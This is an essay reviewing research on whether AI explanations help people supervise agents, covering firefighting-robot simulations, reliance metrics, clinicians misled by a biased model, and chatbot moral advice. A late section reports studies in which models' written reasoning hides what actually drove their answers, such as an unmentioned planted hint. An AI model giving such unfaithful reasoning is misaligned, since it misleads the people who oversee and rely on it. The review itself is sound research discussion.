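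In his doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) says the experiment suggests that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when agents explain potential consequences. They did in the sense that they made more of the decisions themselves. It is less clear that they felt more responsible, because the researchers report no separate test of whether explanations changed the responsibility ratings.

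The researchers interviewed 22 participants about their reasons for taking decisions back. Those who had seen consequences mentioned human control and responsibility five times, those who had seen feature attributions four times, and those without additional information never. The first two counts are practically the same. One participant who saw consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", but this reason refers to the sensitivity number, which all three groups could see.

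### When overruling is good oversight

As in triage, overruling an agent more often does not necessarily mean better oversight. The researchers treat the share of accepted allocations as an objective indicator of control, because it shows whether people intervene or passively comply. But participants overruled the autonomous agent more often than the cautious one and got lower control scores with it. Frequent overruling may mean that people are in control, or that the agent keeps making allocations that need correcting.

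Verhagen and colleagues had proposed a better way to count, borrowed from signal detection theory. When the robot keeps a decision it should have handed over, intervening is a hit and failing to intervene is a miss. When the robot is right to keep a decision, intervening is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrongly kept decisions that the person takes back.

Suppose a robot keeps 20 decisions, five of which it should have handed over. One supervisor takes back all 20. Her hit rate is perfect, but 15 of her interventions are unnecessary, and she might as well operate the robot by remote control. Another supervisor takes back four of the five and none of the others. Most people would say that he supervises better, unless someone died because of the decision he missed.

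Two experts in the focus group said that misses matter for meaningful human control but that unnecessary interventions hardly do. One of them argued that a supervisor who takes back an easy decision keeps her awareness and her responsibility. This is convincing for an isolated decision, but a supervisor who spends attention on easy decisions has less left for hard ones. The experts all regarded a miss caused by overload as a sign that control was lacking. Explanations meant to prevent misses could therefore eventually cause them if they prompt many unnecessary interventions.

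The 2025 experiment departs from the experts' advice here, because its interaction component counts both misses and unnecessary interventions as mistakes. By the 4.2 benchmark, the 27 per cent figure is the average hit rate for the autonomous agent. The researchers do not report how many interventions were unnecessary with each type of explanation. Participants who saw consequences took back more decisions at most levels of sensitivity, including some low ones, so some of the additional interventions were probably unnecessary.

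Hits and false alarms don't measure what the supervisor did after taking over. A person can take back the decision about the victim in the rescue example and then make a terrible choice. The only measure of results was the share of victims rescued, which ranged from 82 to 100 per cent. Most participants rescued everyone, and neither the agent nor the explanation made a difference. The researchers had deliberately made the task achievable, so there was little room for improvement. Consequence explanations led people to make more decisions, but the experiment did not establish whether those decisions were good.

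### The ethics of a list of outcomes

The researchers expected consequence explanations to support moral awareness best because such explanations closely match utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. That is a substantial assumption to build into a robot's messages, since other moral views give weight to consequences but also recognise reasons that a list of outcomes leaves out.

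In the rescue example, the commander may have promised the crew that they would not go back in after the last withdrawal. The firefighters accepted danger when they took the job and the victim did not, which may be a reason to risk more for the victim. It may also matter that the same two firefighters have already taken every risk that day. Adding "the crew may lose trust in the commander" to the list of bad results would count the promise only for its effect on morale. It would leave out the commander's reason if she thinks promises bind her even when nobody would find out she had broken them.

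This objection has limits. The explanation lists consequences without adding them up or recommending an option, so a supervisor can read that a firefighter may die and refuse to send anyone because she thinks giving that order would be wrong. The list does influence her attention, because supervisors under pressure may weigh what is on the screen and forget the rest.

Verhagen and colleagues had required that a robot's explanations raise moral awareness without biasing the operator's decisions. Doing both is hard because making someone aware of one consideration tends to give it more weight. The researchers could have checked for this bias in the 2025 experiment by comparing the options people chose with and without the list, but they report only who made each decision. They also gave every participant a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes and used it to balance the groups. It would be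 useful to know whether the consequence explanations mainly affected people who already thought in utilitarian terms.

### Students instead of firefighters

The researchers recruited participants from their university and among personal contacts. All but four were known to be under 35, and nearly two-thirds had a master's degree as their highest qualification. The researchers balanced the groups for age, education, attitude to risk and trust in technology, so the comparison between explanations is still fair. But experienced fire officers might behave differently. They already know what can happen when a crew enters a burning building, so a list of consequences might add little. They might also be more willing to overrule a robot, or quicker to delegate to one that follows the guidelines they were trained in.

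The simulation also removed the worst possible outcome of the hardest decision, which was whether to send in firefighters. Crews always aborted the task if conditions were too dangerous, so none could be killed. A participant who worked this out could send a crew in to see what happened. Real commanders know that they may have to face the families of firefighters who die, which could make them more willing to decide for themselves or more relieved when the robot decides.

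Three student projects at Delft tested other explanations in versions of the same simulation. They are minor evidence, but their results agree. Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, compared explanations of individual allocations with explanations that stated general rules, such as how often certain conditions put a decision above the threshold. With 20 people in each group, she found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or how often people overruled the robot. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, tested explanations that became shorter and more abstract as people gained experience. Her 40 participants overruled about 3 per cent of the robot's allocations with these explanations and 6 per cent with constant ones, a difference that was also not significant.

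Negrila, in *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, found much the same for explanations that people could request. Trust was high and disagreement low whether or not they had this option. She suspects that the visual explanations overloaded people.

Samples this small could have revealed only large effects. In the projects by Pandeva and Ibanez, the ordinary explanations already included feature attributions, so the students compared one fairly detailed explanation with another. Their results fit the larger experiment, in which adding feature attributions to a basic message made little difference. Both students also suggest that participants judged the robot mainly by its behaviour. Participants saw it work reliably and follow the rules, so they may have felt little need to read about its reasons.

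The effect of explanations may also depend on how much the person and the agent rely on each other, as Verhagen found in other simulations. He has since designed TEAMS, a system in which a firefighting robot proposes where to go next, explains why and drives there by itself. This could help in smoke, where an operator can't see much through a camera. Choosing a route is a much narrower task than deciding whether to send people into the fire.

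## Whether explanations help people catch wrong AI advice

The decisions in the firefighting simulation had no agreed answer, so researchers could count how often people overruled the robot, but not how often they were right to. Other experiments use tasks with a known answer, such as finding the way out of a maze or diagnosing a patient whose illness has already been identified. Researchers can then measure whether explanations make people follow wrong advice less often.

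### Switching and keeping

Overreliance is hard to count because a doctor who agrees with a program's wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates, using only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

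The switching rate, or relative AI reliance, is how often people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The keeping rate, or relative self-reliance, is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a doctor reads 100 chest X-rays and decides whether each patient has pneumonia. Her first answers are right in 70 cases, and a program's advice is right in 80. She then does the same with 100 similar X-rays, but this time the program explains its advice.

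| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right in the end, advice only | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 78 |

With advice alone, her switching rate is 8/20 (40 per cent) and her keeping rate is 7/10 (70 per cent). With explanations, the switching rate rises to 14/20 (70 per cent), but the keeping rate falls to 4/10 (40 per cent), so she gives up six correct diagnoses instead of three. She is more accurate overall, but only because the program is usually right. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would approve of the explanations, although it would do even better to let the program decide alone, since the program gets 80 right.

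Neither rate counts the ten cases in which both are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that confirmed her view. They also see an ethical difference between a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of the advice and one who would have been wrong anyway. But an explanation can sometimes reveal a mistake that the person and the program share, as it might have done with the faulty blood-pressure cuff, and the rates would miss this.

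Many other researchers count how often people accept wrong advice. By that measure, the doctor's overreliance rises from 13 cases in 20 to 16 in 20. Percentages from different experiments therefore often cannot be compared. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, found little research on whether they are valid across fields.

Schemmer and colleagues applied their rates to a study in which 199 people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw a feature attribution that highlighted the most influential words. With the highlighting, the switching rate rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while the keeping rate fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. The fall was not significant, but the published test statistic suggests that the true change in the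 keeping rate could be anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five. The researchers' conclusion that people did not simply follow the AI more often is too strong, because the highlighting may have increased acceptance of wrong advice about as much as acceptance of correct advice.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This protects patients only if clinicians notice when the logic is bad. In an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do.

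The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. The first two cases came without AI advice, the next six with it, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

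Three of the six AI cases used a deliberately biased model, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One such model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well. These were heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not infection.

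Without any AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73 per cent of the time. The table adds the reported changes to that baseline.

| Accuracy | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that was not significant according to Healthcare Dive. Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed illnesses that the patients did not have. Jabbour had expected the clinicians to recognize that the model was flawed, because its heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness.

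Some of them may not have known how to read a heatmap. But even a clinician who reads it correctly learns only that the model had a bad basis for its answer, and an 82-year-old patient may still have pneumonia. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that advice can be right when its explanation is wrong, and the reverse. The clinician still has to work out the diagnosis from the symptoms, lab results and X-ray, as she would without advice, but now with a high rating for pneumonia in mind.

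The experiment can't show how often clinicians switched answers or kept their own, because they saw the advice along with the case. It was also a web survey with a relatively young sample and no real patients. The clinicians had little chance to learn how the models behaved from six cases, whereas staff who used a model every day might notice after a few weeks that it labeled everyone over 80 as having pneumonia. Still, the participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, and the researchers had made the flaw as visible as they could.

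Heatmaps added little to good advice either, only 1.5 points with the standard model. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when the researchers added a heatmap, but the further gain was not significant.

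*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* seems more encouraging, but its participants received only correct advice. Explanations that led people to accept any advice, right or wrong, would do just as well in such a test.

### More agreement, right or wrong

If the AI is much better than the people it advises, their accuracy can also rise simply because they follow it blindly. Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this by using tasks, including reading comprehension, in which people and the AI were about equally good. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations in that experiment made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong, even if a human had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people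 did worse than they would have done alone.

Results vary across experiments. Schemmer and colleagues list ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Explanations improved reliance in three comparisons, worsened it in three and had no effect in four. In one of these studies, by Bansal and colleagues, ordinary highlighting worsened reliance, but explanations that varied with the AI's confidence improved it.

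A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in people's performance between AI advice with and without explanations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise write that explanations have rarely helped people and AI complement each other as expected. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some tasks and hurt in others. Overreliance can also change while performance stays the same, because a person may accept more of both wrong and correct advice.

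### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a reason why the results differ. Someone who receives advice can solve the task herself, check the advice, or just follow it. Following takes no effort, so if checking is about as much work as solving, many people will follow. In the reading-comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving.

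Across five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could spot the mistake without solving the maze.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50, but made no clear difference on small and medium-sized ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information, but people who got them followed wrong advice about as often as people who got no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people tried this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

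The account fits most of these results, although the researchers had also predicted an effect on medium-sized mazes and didn't find one. The written directions suggest the account needs refining. Tracing a list of steps through a huge maze is probably still quicker than searching for the exit, but it is much slower than accepting the AI's answer. So a check has to take less effort than solving the maze, and little enough that people would rather check the answer than simply follow it.

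The account also helps to explain why heatmaps did not help the clinicians. In the maze experiments, a path through a wall always meant a wrong exit, and participants could learn this in a training round with feedback. A heatmap over the bones did not guarantee that the diagnosis was wrong. The highlighted words in the hotel reviews gave people even less to check, because no single word proves that a review is fake. People switched to the AI's answer more often with the highlighting, but they may have been persuaded without verifying anything.

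The maze task makes explanations look more useful than they may be elsewhere, because the simulated AI's explanations always revealed its errors. A real system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Designers should therefore provide explanations that users can check against the facts, which a fluent account of the AI's reasoning may not let them do.

### Thinking before the advice appears

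A designer can also make it harder to follow advice without thinking, rather than making the advice easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this with people who estimated calories from photographs of food. They used "cognitive forcing functions" to hinder quick acceptance, for instance by making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this reduced overreliance, but people also accepted less of the correct advice.

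Forced thinking raises the keeping rate and lowers the switching rate. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose forced thinking led the doctor with the 100 X-rays to keep nine of her ten correct diagnoses instead of seven, but to accept correct advice only five times out of 20 instead of eight. Her total would fall from 75 to 74. With a worse program, she would have more correct diagnoses to keep and fewer mistakes for it to correct, so the same change in the rates would help her. Forced thinking would also make sense if following a wrong recommendation did more harm than rejecting a right one.

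People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose between versions of a program by asking which one its doctors preferred could easily end up with the one that led to more mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason added a similar measure to their science quiz, a ten-second pause.

If participants in an experiment have to give a first answer before seeing the advice, the experiment may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use, where the recommendation is on the screen when they open the file. Giving a first answer forces every participant to think about the case beforehand, even those in the control group.

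### Wrong answers with good reasons

Most of these experiments used highlighting or other simple explanations, whereas language models can write a convincing paragraph for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier findings that such text leads people to rely too much on the AI, because they tend to believe explanations that sound plausible without examining their logic.

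In a Wharton School preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult an AI assistant while solving seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, suppose a coat and a scarf cost 110 euros together, and the coat costs 100 euros more than the scarf. Many people think the scarf costs 10 euros, but it costs 5. The assistant ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short reason. Because the researchers scripted the mistakes, the model's age matters less than usual.

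In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that wrong advice did harm. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

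This counts against the idea that people will check advice if checking is easy. It takes only a few seconds to work out that if the scarf costs 10 euros, the coat costs 110 and the total is 120. Perhaps people didn't think to check because the wrong answer didn't look odd, whereas a path that turns blue at a wall is hard to miss. A check may need to be conspicuous as well as easy. People may also have had good reason to trust the assistant, since outside the laboratory such assistants get simple puzzles wrong much less than half the time.

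Motivation helped, as it had with the mazes. In an experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they got from the assistant, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. Because the rewards and the feedback came together, it's unclear which made the difference. Even these people solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles for which the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they worked without it.

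Shaw and Nave didn't test whether the assistant's reasons mattered, because it always gave them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares advice with and without natural-language explanations. People rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, not a significant difference. Overall appropriate reliance rose by two to four percentage points with explanations, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice.

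This supports the older finding that explanations do little to help people catch mistakes. It more weakly supports Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make people accept more wrong advice, because the small increase here could be due to chance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that seeing the underlying evidence might help people more than reading the AI's explanations. Participants could use both when making a decision. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. These correlations are fairly weak, and some people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the AI. Still, the pattern fits the idea that evidence lets people check an answer, while explanations mostly encourage them to accept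 it.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit did not make people noticeably more willing to accept the assistant's wrong advice, because they accepted most of it anyway. Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to make people depend more on the assistant. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They consulted the assistant on 49.9 per cent of the puzzles where it was available, compared with 53.9 per cent for people without a limit. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for people without a limit.

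The time limit reduced the share of correct answers on puzzles without the assistant from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if time ran out, so part of this drop may come from people who were still thinking.

They also argue that a correct assistant can protect people from the effects of time pressure. Under the time limit, frequent users with a correct assistant solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles, while people who rarely or never used it solved 34.0 per cent. But people chose how often to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Correct advice raised scores a great deal, but it did not reduce the effect of time pressure, which in the pooled data from all three experiments lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without the assistant and with a correct one.

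The health professionals in the Dutch triage interviews said they left explanations unread because of time pressure. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that more time alone would not have made them reject bad advice, although having 30 seconds to solve a puzzle is a very different kind of pressure from having a queue of patients who are getting worse.

### Checking a moral recommendation

A recommendation about who gets the last intensive-care bed combines facts with a moral judgement. The lessons from mazes and X-rays apply to the factual part, where an explanation should point the doctor to readings she can check.

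The moral judgement has no agreed correct answer, so nobody can calculate a switching or keeping rate for it. To check whether the man's larger gain outweighs the woman's earlier arrival and her dependent husband, the doctor has to weigh these considerations herself, as she would to make the decision without advice. If checking the advice and making the decision are the same task, no explanation can make checking easier than deciding. An explanation can still make the decision easier by bringing the relevant facts together, as a consequence explanation does, but the doctor still has to weigh them.

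Some moral mistakes are easy to spot, however. Suppose the hospital forbids age preferences, and a feature attribution shows that the agent gave the man points for being 45. The doctor doesn't need to weigh anything to see that this breaks the rule. The word "age" is also much easier to understand than a coloured patch over the bones. But like a clinician who had understood the heatmap, she still wouldn't know whether the agent's choice was wrong, because the man may still be the right choice for other reasons. It would help if the agent could show her the ranking without the age points.

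People making moral decisions rarely get the immediate feedback that the puzzle-solvers had. Thinking first carries over better because it doesn't require a known right answer. If the doctor records her own choice before she sees the recommendation, she will at least know when the agent has changed her mind, and she can ask herself why. This takes time that she may not have on a crowded ward, and it might lead her to reject some good advice. She should also record her main reason, because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people may look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. She might then notice if the agent picked the same patient for a different reason.

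## Moral advice from chatbots, with and without reasons

A doctor who can't decide between a patient with a dependent husband and a patient who would gain more in survival could ask a chatbot. It would probably recommend one of them and give reasons. The reasons might help her think, or they might only make the recommendation easier to accept. Even when a dilemma has no agreed answer, experimenters can give people opposite advice and measure how far apart their judgements end up.

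### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question, but some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

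They kept three answers on each side and showed one to each participant in an online experiment. Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can save the five only by pushing a large stranger into the trolley's path. Most people accept the sacrifice in the switch version but reject it in the bridge version. The researchers attributed the same advice to an AI chatbot for some participants and to a "moral advisor" for the others.

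The advice changed people's judgements in both dilemmas, whichever source they believed it came from (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons). In the bridge dilemma, most people agreed with whichever advice they received. If the groups were about equal in size, the test statistics imply that support for the sacrifice was higher when ChatGPT advised for it than when it advised against it, by roughly 35 percentage points in the bridge dilemma and 25 in the switch dilemma.

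Krügel and colleagues write that the advice had almost the same effect when people knew it came from a chatbot. This is fair for the switch dilemma, but in the bridge dilemma the chatbot's advice had a weaker effect than the adviser's. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), so knowing the source may have slightly reduced the advice's influence.

The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. Limiting the analysis to people who noticed what they had read makes sense, but it could exaggerate the advice's influence if people who went against the advice were more likely to misremember it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it had more effect.

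Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Most of them were probably right, so this figure alone doesn't show that they underestimated its influence. Better evidence is that the judgements they thought they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had received, in all four comparisons. Participants also thought others were easier to sway, since only 67 per cent expected other participants to have judged the same way without advice.

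Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, their slides for a seminar that September. The trolley results don't support a claim that strong. A 35-point gap is large, but it also means that the direction of the advice didn't affect most people's judgement.

### The same advice without an argument

Krügel and colleagues had described ChatGPT's arguments as "well-phrased but not particularly deep", which raised the question of whether the arguments mattered at all. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they report an experiment from May 2023 with 1,269 participants and one sacrificial dilemma. The eight conditions varied whether the advice supported or opposed the sacrifice, whether it included a short argument, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or a moral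 adviser.

People accepted advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whether the advice was from the moral adviser or the chatbot. A study of this size could easily miss a five-percentage-point increase in how often people followed the advice, but the result makes a large effect unlikely.

The researchers suggest that advice offers people a way out of the dilemma. Somebody dies whichever option a person chooses in the trolley problem, and working out which outcome is worse is unpleasant. A recommendation lets people stop thinking about it, even without a supporting argument. On this reading, chatbots worsen an existing temptation because they offer advice on almost anything at any time. The journal version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious and says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

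*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some evidence for this from two studies with 1,925 people in total. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were more influenced by advice, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. That is what one would expect of people who want to be rid of a decision. However, Ikeda also found that decisions based on negative emotions were particularly hard to influence. If people took advice to escape distress, those decisions should have been among the easiest to influence.

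People who take moral advice may be avoiding effort more than distress. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff reports four studies in which AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive, and concludes that people use AI advice as a shortcut to save effort. But people were more likely to revise a decision when they found the advice helpful, which suggests that they considered its content.

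### Why the arguments added so little

The 2025 result has other possible explanations. ChatGPT's arguments may have been too weak to add anything. People may have supplied their own arguments when ChatGPT gave none. Or the dilemma may be so balanced, and its considerations so obvious, that a short argument makes no difference.

The best test so far is in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), which used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after finding that it would sell for $300 online. In the third study, 663 people in Britain answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). They then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which advised them to choose the selfish option, and answered again. The assistant gave one group sensible reasons for its advice. It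 gave another group a recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, and a third group absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

| Advice to choose the selfish option | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| With sensible reasons | about 10 points |
| Without reasons | 7 points |
| With absurd reasons | −7 points (towards the altruistic option) |

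The first figure is calculated from the published averages. Landes and colleagues conclude that sensible reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation alone did. The difference between 10 and 7 points was not significant, but judging from the published statistics, sensible reasons could have added anything from nothing to about seven points. The result is consistent with the 2025 experiment, but it doesn't show that reasons are useless.

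Before the advice, people in the first two groups averaged 25 on the scale, so they leaned clearly towards the altruistic option. Reasons still added little, which counts against the idea that they add little only when a dilemma is finely balanced.

It is still possible that the reasons were weak. The third study used only selfish advice, and in an earlier study by the same researchers, people rated the quality of selfish advice for six such dilemmas at an average of only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. They may have rated it low because they disliked its conclusion, but it is still generous to call arguments like "your uncle will understand a smart financial move" good reasons.

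People may also have supplied their own reasons. The version without reasons repeated that the laptop could be sold for $300 instead of $200, which is the main reason to sell it online. The trolley problem itself states that five lives are at stake against one. Landes and colleagues interpret the results as deference, meaning that people changed their answers because the assistant recommended it. But a bare recommendation may also lead people to reconsider an argument they already know. A better test would use recommendations whose reasons people couldn't guess.

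Absurd reasons backfired, which is a problem for the simplest version of the idea that people follow advice to escape a decision. People who only wanted to escape it could have ignored the reasons and taken the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this result, so another study should confirm it. They suggest that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, follow it. That account seems the most plausible, and it explains why a moral argument doesn't have to be good for people to follow the advice.

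Their second study is more worrying for anyone supervising an agent. In it, 490 people first asked an assistant about everyday problems, and the researchers had set it to give half of them useless answers. It told one person who asked about lazy teammates that the solution was daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this assistant's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the competent version. But when both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, it shifted people's judgements about equally. A reasonable-looking recommendation from an agent might therefore still sway a doctor who had seen it make ridiculous mistakes all week.

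### Explaining an answer and arguing for it

These experiments are about justifications, which differ from explanations in the strict sense. An explanation describes how a system reached its output, such as "The man ranked higher because the model gave 50 points of survival gain more weight than an earlier arrival." A justification gives reasons why the output is right, such as "Doctors should use a scarce bed where it does the most good." People ask for both with the word "why", and chatbots often mix them in one paragraph.

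A justification can be good even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Suppose the bed agent again ranks patients lower if they were admitted at night, and a language model then writes a paragraph in favour of whichever patient ranked higher. For a woman admitted at 2 a.m., it might write that her heart condition limits what intensive care can achieve. The doctor checks the file, sees that this is true and agrees. Such checks will never show the doctor that the agent ranks night admissions lower, because almost every patient's file contains some true fact that supports giving the bed to someone else.

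A justification may still help her decide, as a colleague's argument would, but it can persuade her without giving her any more control over the agent. To supervise the agent, she has to predict what it will do with other patients, and she can learn little about that from an argument about this patient unless the agent actually relied on it. A faulty explanation can at least reveal a faulty agent, but if a system always argues well for its output, its good and bad recommendations look alike.

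### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning looks like an explanation of the answer because it comes first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if it correctly describes the computation that caused the answer. A chain of thought can therefore be flawless and persuasive without being faithful, and a faithful one can contain bad reasoning because the model may have reasoned badly.

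Researchers often test for this by planting a hint in the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. On the ward, the hint might be a line in the notes saying that the consultant favours the man. The model could switch its recommendation to him and still write only about survival.

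The evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several experiments found that models often use hints without mentioning them, and some models keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and cites evidence that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user.

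This is discouraging for moral advice, because a model may need written steps to get through a long calculation but can choose between two patients without any. The reasons it gives for a moral recommendation may therefore be less likely to be the ones that produced it. This is an inference from other kinds of task, but ChatGPT's answers from 2022 fit it. ChatGPT gave opposite recommendations on the same question and argued for each. Its arguments did not mention what made the difference, which may have been the wording or chance.

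A hospital could test an agent's reasons instead of trusting them. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factors that a model called decisive and check whether its answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. If the bed agent writes that it based its recommendation on survival and gave the husband no weight, the hospital can swap the two survival estimates and see whether the recommendation switches, then delete the mention of the husband and see whether it stays the same. This takes many runs, so the hospital should do it in the months before the agent is used on the ward. The results would provide the kind of evidence that the tracking condition requires, which the hospital can't get by reading the agent's arguments.

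### Longer conversations

The trolley experiments used a single screen of text, but people can argue with a chatbot. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, with about 50 exchanges per person, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas alone once more.

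Each chatbot strengthened the way of thinking it argued from and left the other unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow moral rules and by 0.98 in that to judge by consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues think that participants had absorbed the arguments. They may be right, but participants judged the same dilemmas each time and could have remembered the conclusions. No group received a chatbot's conclusions without its arguments, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that arguments add little. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement of a trolley dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments, but the reported reversals also don't show whether disagreement without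 arguments would have had the same effect.

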